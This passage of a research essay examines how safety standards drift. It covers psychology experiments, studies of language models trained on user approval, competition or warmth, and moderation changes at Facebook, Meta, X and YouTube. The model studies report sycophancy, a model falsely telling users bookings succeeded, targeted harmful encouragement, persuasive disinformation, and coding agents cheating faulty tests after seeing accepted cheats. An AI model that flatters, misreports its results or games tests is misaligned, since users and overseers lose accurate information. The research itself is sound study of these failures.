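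The rule for comparing versions is enough to produce the result in this example, even if nobody is careless, greedy or biased. A fixed limit can also fail if the company doesn't respect it. NASA, for example, kept flying the shuttle after O-ring erosion had passed the calculated maximum. The limit may also be wrong. If staff find that many of the "unsafe" responses were sensible answers to medical questions, they have a good reason to change the test or raise the limit, but they would have to make that decision openly.

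### Near misses

Most people do not do these sums, and psychologists have studied what they infer instead. Robin Dillon, whose team counted NASA's fault reports, and Catherine Tinsley looked at near misses, events that could have caused harm but by luck did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they argued that organisations fail to learn from near misses because they count them as successes.

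*How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), by Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, describes an experiment in which business students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission succeeded, some that it failed, and others that a design flaw had caused a fault, which did no damage only because of where the sun happened to be. Participants judged the manager about as favorably after this lucky escape as after the success.

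In another experiment, a simulated Mars rover mission, Dillon and Tinsley gave everybody the same failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. Dillon and Tinsley think a near miss makes people feel safer even if the risk they calculate stays the same. AI companies are in a somewhat different position because nobody gives them a reliable failure rate. They can therefore reasonably take some reassurance from past luck, as in the fall from 50% to 38% above, and a team goes wrong only if it takes much more than that.

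How people describe a near miss also affects how careful they are afterwards. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the user checks with a pharmacist before taking it. A company could record this as "no harm" or as "harm prevented by a pharmacist", and the experiments suggest that the second label would make staff more careful.

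AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety professionals, calls this research "unequivocal" and says that people find near misses reassuring far more often than alarming. That seems too strong, since the leading researchers it names are Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, who did the research. *Management Science* has retracted neither of their papers, but people outside the group need to test the effect further.

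The independent evidence is better for outcome bias, the broader habit of judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate more highly if the patient survived, even though the surgeon knew the same odds in both cases. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and got the same result. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested a related finding, that chance outcomes change people's views of how ethical a decision was, and its main analysis did not confirm the original effect.

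### Gradual misconduct

The experiment that seems to fit the drift explanation best is no longer reliable evidence. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested whether people accept cheating more readily if it grows slowly. In their first study, 76 people, mostly students, looked at pictures of a jar containing about $10 in pennies and approved or rejected another person's estimate of the total. Half the participants saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round to $14.

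Participants earned 4% of every estimate they approved. Each time, there was a one in ten chance of a check, which would cost them $5 if they had approved an estimate more than 10% away from the truth. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents, against an expected penalty of 50 cents, so the "amoral calculator" would have approved it in either group. But over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same estimates, the gradual group approved 52% of them and the abrupt group 24%.

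The same pattern appeared in three more studies, with 74, 148 and 65 participants. When participants made their own estimates after watching the numbers rise gradually, they guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the abrupt group, as if they had partly come to believe the inflated figures. The difference between the groups remained when participants received a flat fee (31% against 16%), and even when they earned money for spotting bad estimates (19% against 3%).

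In February 2025, Max Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's collaborators account for their joint work, that he had taken part in a failed direct replication of one representative study. He also wrote that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he had never had the raw data. At least one published statistic is also odd. The test in the second study includes 200 decisions, but 74 people judging two pictures each would make only 148. The difference between the groups would still be significant with 148 decisions, and the error may be innocent.

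Investigators have found much more serious problems in some of Gino's other work. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* was the first of four blog posts that set out evidence of fraud in four papers she had co-written. According to Magzter's *The Fraudulent Science of Success*, Harvard's internal report concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in those four. The university dismissed her in May 2025. Gino denies committing fraud. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and a failed replication does not prove that anybody fabricated its data. But one of its authors, who has no access to the raw data, has disowned the results, so nobody else should rely on them.

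In *The Slippery Slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) studied how people's own cheating develops. They gave participants problems to solve over several rounds and let them cheat for money. By the team's account, quoted by Big Think, 50% cheated in the first round for 25 cents a problem, and 60% in the last for $2.50. Among participants who had been unable to cheat earlier, only about 30% cheated in the last round. This comparison cannot separate the effect of small steps from the effect of having cheated before, so a company that breaks one large rule might also find the next one easier to break.

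Reeck and Ariely (2025), in *Dishonest behavior can transition to continuous ethical transgressions*, describe how Welsh's team looked for the mechanism. Just before the final round, participants answered questions about how much they excused their behaviour. Those whose rewards had risen gradually made more excuses, and people who made more excuses cheated more. In another version, participants first wrote down an outcome they wanted to avoid and how they would avoid it, which reduced cheating at the end. The paper still stands, but it needs a large independent replication before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

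Garrett and colleagues (2016) looked for a cause in the brain. They also asked participants to estimate the pennies in jars, and as the review *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* explains, a false estimate could help or harm the participant or a partner. Dishonesty grew over successive trials when it benefited the participant. The team scanned the brains of 25 people and found that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less as their dishonesty grew. A bigger drop predicted a bigger lie on the next trial. Tali Sharot, one of the researchers, thinks that people feel less bad each time. The scans fit that interpretation but do not measure guilt, and Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist at the University of Reading, told Scientific American that a larger sample was needed.

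Dan Ariely, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 one, has also faced allegations about the data in a 2012 paper he wrote with Gino, Bazerman and others on whether people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. According to City Journal, somebody doctored the data for at least two of its three experiments, apparently in separate incidents. The journal that published the paper retracted it in 2021. Ariely denies fabricating anything. The allegations do not concern the brain study, whose authors have not retracted it.

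Reeck and Ariely have posted the data from their three new experiments online. In a pilot, 36 students said which side of a box had more dots. They earned 5 cents for answering "right" and half a cent for "left", whether or not the answer was correct. On trials with more dots on the left, they answered incorrectly 9% of the time when answers were unpaid and 51% when they were paid. Nineteen of the 36 eventually gave the higher-paying answer on every remaining trial in the round, and their answers became faster.

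Reeck and Ariely interpret participants' speed as a sign that they had stopped weighing right and wrong. But someone who has decided to press the profitable button no longer needs to look at the dots, and would be fast for that reason alone. One participant began cheating continuously on the third trial, which looks much more like a deliberate choice than drift. Others switched as late as the 89th. The group average would not show this difference, just as the overall trend in a company's rules may not show how it made each decision.

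Small steps do not always make people behave worse. PsyPost's *When ‘golden opportunity’ to bribe arises, it’s hard to pass up* (2017) reports four studies in which people were more likely to engage in serious bribery when the opportunity came suddenly than when they had worked up to it through minor favours. The researchers, Nils Köbis and colleagues, called this a "steep cliff" instead of a slippery slope. If the same holds for companies, investigators who look only for gradual loosening could miss more important decisions, such as suddenly dropping a rule to win a contract.

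### When threats become rarer

Sometimes a long run of safety makes people stricter. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people started to call purplish dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people started to apply those labels to milder cases. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to be consistent.

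This could push an AI company towards over-refusal. If a chatbot seldom says anything dangerous, its safety reviewers may begin to flag replies they would once have passed, and the rules would become stricter even though the replies were no more dangerous than before. People who later complained that the company had become too cautious would be partly right.

Levari's team also found the reverse, that people used the word "blue" more narrowly when blue dots became more common. If people rate the responses of the invented chatbot whose unsafe responses rose from 2% to 8%, they may judge borderline ones less harshly as they see more bad ones. The measured rate would then rise more slowly than the real one.

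Lyu, Levari and colleagues later reproduced this finding in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (2021), but only when participants did not learn whether their answers were correct. When participants got accurate feedback after each answer, they became more reluctant to report rare targets and missed more of them. Reviewers at an AI company seldom find out whether a reply hurt anybody, so the version without feedback may be closer to their work. But they do hear from users who dislike refusals, and neither experiment tested the effect of hearing about only one kind of mistake.

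### From students to product teams

Most participants in these experiments were students who worked alone for small sums. A product team has specialists, test results and colleagues who can object, and it may discuss one change for weeks. All of this could correct one person's false sense of safety, but it could also reinforce it, as it did at NASA, where each level of management relied on analysis from the level below. Gino and Bazerman suggested that their participants might have approved bad estimates more readily because they knew that somebody else would check a few. They did not test this, but the same thing could plausibly happen in a company where several teams each assume that another will catch a problem.

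Lack of experience probably does not explain the near-miss results. NASA staff and contractors were among those who judged the spacecraft manager, and Tinsley and colleagues found their effect in groups with different amounts of real experience with the hazards. But the participants read short scenarios and made one decision at a time, with no career or launch date at stake. The experiments can show that professionals make this mistake, but not how often a company's safety review would fail to catch it.

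The cheating experiments are less similar to a product team's work. The jar and dots tasks have right answers, and participants earn money by ignoring them. An employee who relaxes a chatbot's rule about medicines usually faces an open question, and may be right to relax it. NASA's engineers were not cheating when they accepted damaged O-rings. These experiments are better evidence of how someone who has knowingly broken a rule comes to break it again, which is closer to deliberate choice than to drift. They would apply better to a company whose staff already believed an update was unsafe and had a bonus that depended on shipping it.

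## Experiments on models trained to please or to compete

Training a language model to win users' approval can make unsafe replies more common even when nobody has relaxed a rule, whereas in the experiments on people, somebody had to choose each dishonest answer. Researchers have tested this with simulated users, human volunteers and, most recently, teams of AI agents.

### How a new reward outweighs an old one

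The combined score in reinforcement learning can be a weighted sum of the separate reward signals. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine because she feels better. A candid reply advises her to ask her doctor first, while a flattering one praises her for trusting her own body. In this invented example, a safety signal gives the candid reply 0.90 and the flattering one 0.65. Engineers then add a signal for user approval, which gives the two replies 0.40 and 0.90, and multiply it by a weight, w:

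score = safety + w × approval

| Weight of approval (w) | Score of candid reply | Score of flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 8% |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 62% |

The flattering reply takes the lead once w passes 0.5.

The last column shows that flattering replies become more common even before they score higher than candid ones. Engineers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its previous behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also uses this standard set-up. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply against the candid one by e^(d/β), where d is the flattering reply's score minus the candid one's, and β is the strength of the penalty. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and that the model was equally likely to write either reply before training. At a weight of 0.4,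 the candid reply still scores higher, but flattering replies are about five times as common as they would be without the approval signal.

How much of this damage an approval signal does depends on what users like. If they prefer the safer, candid reply, the signal does no such damage, and adding it would increase that reply's lead.

### What users approve of

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people often prefer a chatbot that takes their side. They first tested 11 models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

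Next, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had set either to endorse or to disapprove of the person's behaviour. After eight rounds, people whose behaviour was endorsed rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher.

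Two more experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma, found the same pattern and tested two possible remedies. Neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI significantly reduced the effect on their judgments, although people trusted advice labeled as AI-written less than advice they believed a person had written.

The less sycophantic chatbot actively disapproved of what people had done, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. Cheng's team had considered using neutral replies instead, but participants often read them as approval. The study also measured what people said they would do after one conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States. Even so, a company that trained on ratings like these would reward replies that made people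 less willing to apologise.

### Training on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with new conversations.

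Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one set of conversations, users described an urge such as gambling or drinking and gave good ratings to replies that supported it. The trained model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medicines from work was clever. In another set, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the tool and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

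The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy-style conversations susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. In this experiment, it could identify susceptible users from notes that described them as gullible or dependent. In a follow-up experiment, the model had no such clues at the start, so it had to rely on the conversation itself and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

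Safety measures helped less than the team had expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking task, however, the model trained on filtered data stopped inventing successful bookings and began to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the original training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

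The study's main limitation is that the researchers created the conflict between approval and safety by making simulated users reward bad advice and making every booking fail. The results show what training can do under those conditions, and a version with Google's Gemma-2 models produced similar harm. But the results do not show how often real users create such conditions or whether a company would give in to the pressure. Williams and colleagues kept training until user satisfaction stopped rising, whereas a product team can look at the replies and change the reward.

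*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot already in public use, describes models that predicted whether a user would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. The predictions agreed closely with the team's main measure of quality, so they seemed useful as rewards. But users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and seldom gave one for a clarifying question. After an experiment failed, the team decided against using the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It kept them as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies, so user approval still had some influence. OpenAI had already run into a similar problem with thumbs-up data in ChatGPT.

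### Competing for an audience

A company may also train a model to beat rivals. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two versions of a text, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. The researchers used one method that trained the model to imitate the winning version and a second that also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories.

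The table gives the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training by the second method.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
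| Social media disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model, for instance, advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49, and this 188.6% increase is the paper's most striking figure. Most of the other changes were much smaller. Llama's disinformation fell even though the model became slightly better at winning attention.

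The link between winning and misleading people is also weaker than the paper's title implies. Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after training, but more of them were misleading. The increase was only a handful of pitches, and fine-tuning itself or chance could explain it. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populism rose again, but campaign disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

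Human participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training on simulated customers had therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people, although the test did not establish whether false claims were the reason. The study did not examine how companies respond to such results. However, when the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, OpenAI's service rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

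### Training for warmth

Engineers can also make a model less reliable by changing its tone, even without rewarding it for approval or winning. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

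The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the model and test. This average increase is somewhat below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London.

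Refusals of harmful requests and most scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. A company that monitored only these measures would have concluded that the new tone was harmless. Asking for warmth in the system prompt, without retraining, also increased errors in some tests, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models performed about as well as the originals or better. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) questions whether warmth caused the damage. It argues that the training data may have differed too much from the models' earlier training data, and that the proper comparison is with a model trained on the same data without any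 special tone.

The choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since the warm and cold models trained on the same ones. But cold replies may also be shorter or more direct than warm ones, which could itself improve accuracy. A neutral version would give a better estimate of how much harm warmth does. Ibrahim's team also acknowledges that companies may use more sophisticated training that avoids the trade-off. The team suggests rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, but did not test either.

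### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

The engineers Vaughan studied accepted new damage partly because they had accepted similar damage before. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined the effect of an accepted violation directly, using AI agents instead of people. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each able to read files, write code and run tests.

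Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test required.

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Agents also copied an accepted cheat in 72 of 84 cases when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after being told that the system would accept any code that passed the visible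 tests. Among agents with an empty team record who were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

Vaid suggests that the label may have acted as permission, or that the record may simply have shown agents how to pass a test that honest code could not. There is evidence for both. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated, so agents can evidently learn a shortcut even from a rejected example.

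This happened much faster than the drift at NASA. A single accepted example was often enough, and the agents' underlying models did not change. The effect also depended on how much of the earlier work an agent could see. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents cheated on the second problem if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first, against 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed a single persistent cheat in networks of 256 agents. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

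Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher supplied the first cheat. People in a company also have reputations, careers and memories of earlier projects, which could make them more or less likely to follow a bad example.

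Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After reading a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record listed it as accepted. When there was no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Vaid recommends that systems accept code only after it has passed hidden tests, but the experiments did not try this.

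## How social media companies tightened and loosened their safety rules

Social media companies were changing their products every week and judging the changes by A/B tests long before chatbots became popular. Leaks, lawsuits and regulators have since made many of the companies' internal documents public, so outsiders can often learn what staff knew when a company changed a rule. Whistleblowers and plaintiffs tend to publish the documents that look worst, so the public ones are not a fair sample.

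### Facebook's feed and the 2020 election

Facebook ranks posts in a user's feed by a weighted score, much as reinforcement learning combines several reward signals. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations with friends, over passive viewing. He said this would be better for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on the site. According to internal documents described by the Wall Street Journal in 2021, staff also worried that users were posting and commenting less. The new formula gave a like 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30.

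Arguments attract a lot of comments. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and European political parties told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now spread best. In 2020 Facebook removed part of the boost for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the fix to other subjects if it substantially reduced interactions.

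The Washington Post reported a similar problem with emoji reactions, including the angry face, which Facebook at first counted as five likes. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence but used Facebook as much as before.

Nobody seems to have wanted an angrier feed in 2018, so the original harm was probably an unintended effect of the new weights, but managers had the research when they made the later decisions. They learned, rather slowly, to correct the weight of the angry-face reaction, and they deliberately limited the other fix to protect interactions. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing since long before it existed. That is true, and the documents are much better evidence of what the formula promoted than of its effect on politics.

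Before the November 2020 US election, Facebook prepared dozens of temporary "break glass" measures, such as demoting posts that its software only suspected of inciting violence. After the vote, it also gave more weight to news publishers it rated as reliable. The New York Times reported that some employees wanted to keep this change, but Guy Rosen, who ran the company's safety work, said it had always been temporary. Facebook had lifted many of the measures by 6 January 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol, and hurried to restore some of them that day.

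Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, defended lifting the measures by saying that such blunt tools had also caught a lot of innocent content. Facebook kept some measures, including a ban on recommending political groups. But the same New York Times article described an experiment in which Facebook weakened a safeguard for business reasons. The company had trained a program to demote posts that users would consider "bad for the world". The program worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the team weakened the demotion until the drop disappeared, and managers approved that version.

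In December 2020 Facebook also broke up its civic integrity team, which had worked on elections, and moved the staff to other groups. Frances Haugen, a former member who later leaked thousands of company documents, said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest in safety. Rosen said Facebook had moved the team into a larger safety organisation so its work could be used more widely. Both accounts could be true, since specialists can work more widely and still lose a manager whose only job is to argue for them.

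### Meta's changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with "Community Notes", which users write to add context to misleading posts. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct and began to rely more on user reports to find less serious violations, instead of searching for them automatically. Zuckerberg said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

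Meta had evidence that its rules were removing too much content. It was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes, not counting action against large spam attacks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the admission. EFF (2025) noted that automated moderation had wrongly censored a lot of LGBTQ+ content, and said it generally supported moves towards free expression whatever the political motive.

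These mistakes are a good reason to use filters more carefully, but they do not explain why Meta changed which statements it allowed. According to CNN (2025), Meta dropped a ban on saying that a protected group does not or should not exist, and began allowing arguments for keeping people out of military, police and teaching jobs because of their gender. EFF had published its praise before it learned of these revisions, which it called concerning.

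The timing also suggests a political motive. Isaac and Schleifer (2025) described the company as repositioning itself for the new presidency in their New York Times article *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*. Donald Trump said the changes were "probably" a response to his past threats against Zuckerberg. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation decisions, complained in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that the company had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". It also said Meta had published nothing about any earlier study of their effect on human rights.

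Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change and its main drawback in a video, so unnoticed drift is the least plausible explanation. Meta had learned something about its mistakes, and it also deliberately accepted more harmful posts in return for more speech. Zuckerberg may sincerely have changed his mind about the right balance, but the choice also suited the incoming government. Without private messages from the time, nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered.

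Meta's later figures show that it halved its mistaken removals in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gave a reduction of more than 75%. These reductions may overstate any improvement in accuracy, because a company that removes fewer posts will also make fewer mistakes. If a company removes 1,000 posts and 150 of those removals are wrong, removing half as many posts at the same error rate cuts its mistakes to 75.

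Precision, the share of removals that are correct, avoids this problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures: more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. If the December 2024 estimate of 80% to 90% is comparable, precision has improved by between 1 and 12 percentage points. But it does not measure how much harmful material stays up.

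Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts breaking its rules. Prevalence stayed fairly steady for most kinds of content. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was working to reduce mistaken removals |
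| April–June 2025 | Higher again | Changes to reduce mistaken removals |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

The last two explanations come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). In each report, Meta compared its figures mainly with the previous period's and described prevalence as largely consistent, with a few exceptions. Over the whole series, the rate roughly tripled. This is a real example of the moving baseline in the invented chatbot test, although some of the increase came from the way Meta measured the rate. Reviewers changed how they labelled samples in 2025, and Meta planned to use AI for the measurements from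 2026.

Meta admitted that its own changes had increased violent content in spring 2025. It tightened its guidance to reviewers and later adjusted its detection software. It also used language models to find more nudity on Facebook, and the prevalence of nudity there fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. These steps are some evidence that Meta still cared about its standards.

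Outside researchers found a larger increase in abuse against politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning group, examined nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after the change. Violent threats quadrupled, according to AFP's *Watchdog* (2026). Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900.

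Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased in 2025. Both findings could be right, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of Facebook and abuse there could multiply without affecting the overall rate. Meta also counts only what breaks its rules, so statements it began to allow in January 2025 would no longer count as hateful conduct. The campaigners' figures have a different weakness. Their second period began as a new president took office, which may itself have made political arguments angrier. A comparison with similar comments on a platform that kept its rules would help separate the effect of Meta's rule change from that of the new presidency.

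### Twitter after its sale to Elon Musk

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and quickly cut its staff. *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives figures that Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to obtain. Between the day before the sale and the end of May 2023, the number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55. Total trust and safety staff fell by 30%, from 4,062 to 2,849. X kept most of its contract moderators, so it lost a larger share of the people who built its safety tools than of those who reviewed posts.

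Musk had promised that a council with diverse views would meet before the company restored any banned accounts. Within a month he announced a general amnesty, and in December the company disbanded its existing advisory council without replacing it. X told the regulator that it had restored 6,103 accounts, apparently in Australia alone, including 194 that had been banned for hateful conduct. It said it had assessed the risk of each one, but it did not monitor them more closely afterwards. The typical time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for public posts and from 16 to 28 hours for private messages.

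Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, compared hate speech on the platform before and after Musk bought it. They collected English posts containing slurs during random five-minute periods from January 2022 to June 2023 and used software to remove harmless ones. Of 100 remaining posts they sampled, 91 were clearly hateful. Hateful posts were about 50% more common after the sale, while ordinary posts increased by only 8%. Weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70%.

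The increase began shortly before Musk took over, so the staff cuts cannot have started it. Hickey's team suggests that users may have anticipated looser rules, and that the company's policies may then have kept the level high, but the study cannot establish either. A large spike in April 2023 followed a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without the worst week, the increase is still 44%.

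X argued that the number of hateful posts mattered less than how many people saw them. Under its policy of "freedom of speech, not reach", it labelled many offensive posts and showed them to fewer people instead of deleting them. It told the Australian regulator that labelled posts received 81% fewer views. Hickey's team had no data on views before the sale, but likes per hateful post rose slightly, from 2.4 to 2.7. The labels may work well on the posts that receive them but have little effect on total views of hateful posts if X leaves most of the others unlabelled.

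The company's own reports show that it relaxed its penalties for hateful conduct, moving from banning people to labelling posts, while suspending far more accounts overall. Twitter suspended 111,000 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022, according to MediaPost's *X Report*. In the same months of 2024, X's *Global Transparency Report H1 2024* counted 2,361 such suspensions and nearly five million hateful posts removed or labelled. Suspensions for all reasons rose from 1.6 million to 5.3 million, and more than half of the 2024 suspensions were for child safety.

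A new owner made this choice deliberately, and he had announced his views before he bought the company. Drift might still explain some of the consequences. For example, with fewer people to build and run the system, reports about private messages could end up waiting 28 hours without anyone deciding that they should.

### YouTube's exceptions for political videos

In December 2020, YouTube began removing videos that claimed fraud had changed the result of that year's US presidential election. It ended the rule in June 2023, after removing tens of thousands of videos. The company said the rule could restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. This argument appeals to experience, but YouTube published no data that would let others check it. The next presidential election, which would make the subject commercially and politically awkward again, was 17 months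 away.

A later change became public only when the New York Times reported it in June 2025. According to the newspaper, YouTube had used training material the previous December to tell moderators to leave up more rule-breaking videos if they were in the public interest. The old guidance allowed this exception if up to a quarter of a video broke the rules, and the new guidance raised the limit to half. The exception covered subjects such as elections, race, gender and immigration.

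YouTube replied that it regularly updates its guidance and that the exceptions apply to a small fraction of videos. It also said it had removed 22% more videos for hateful and abusive content in early 2025 than a year earlier. Some exception makes sense, because a long news programme probably shouldn't be removed for one offensive remark. But the written rules could stay the same while moderators applied them differently, and a researcher who tracked only public policy changes would have missed the change.

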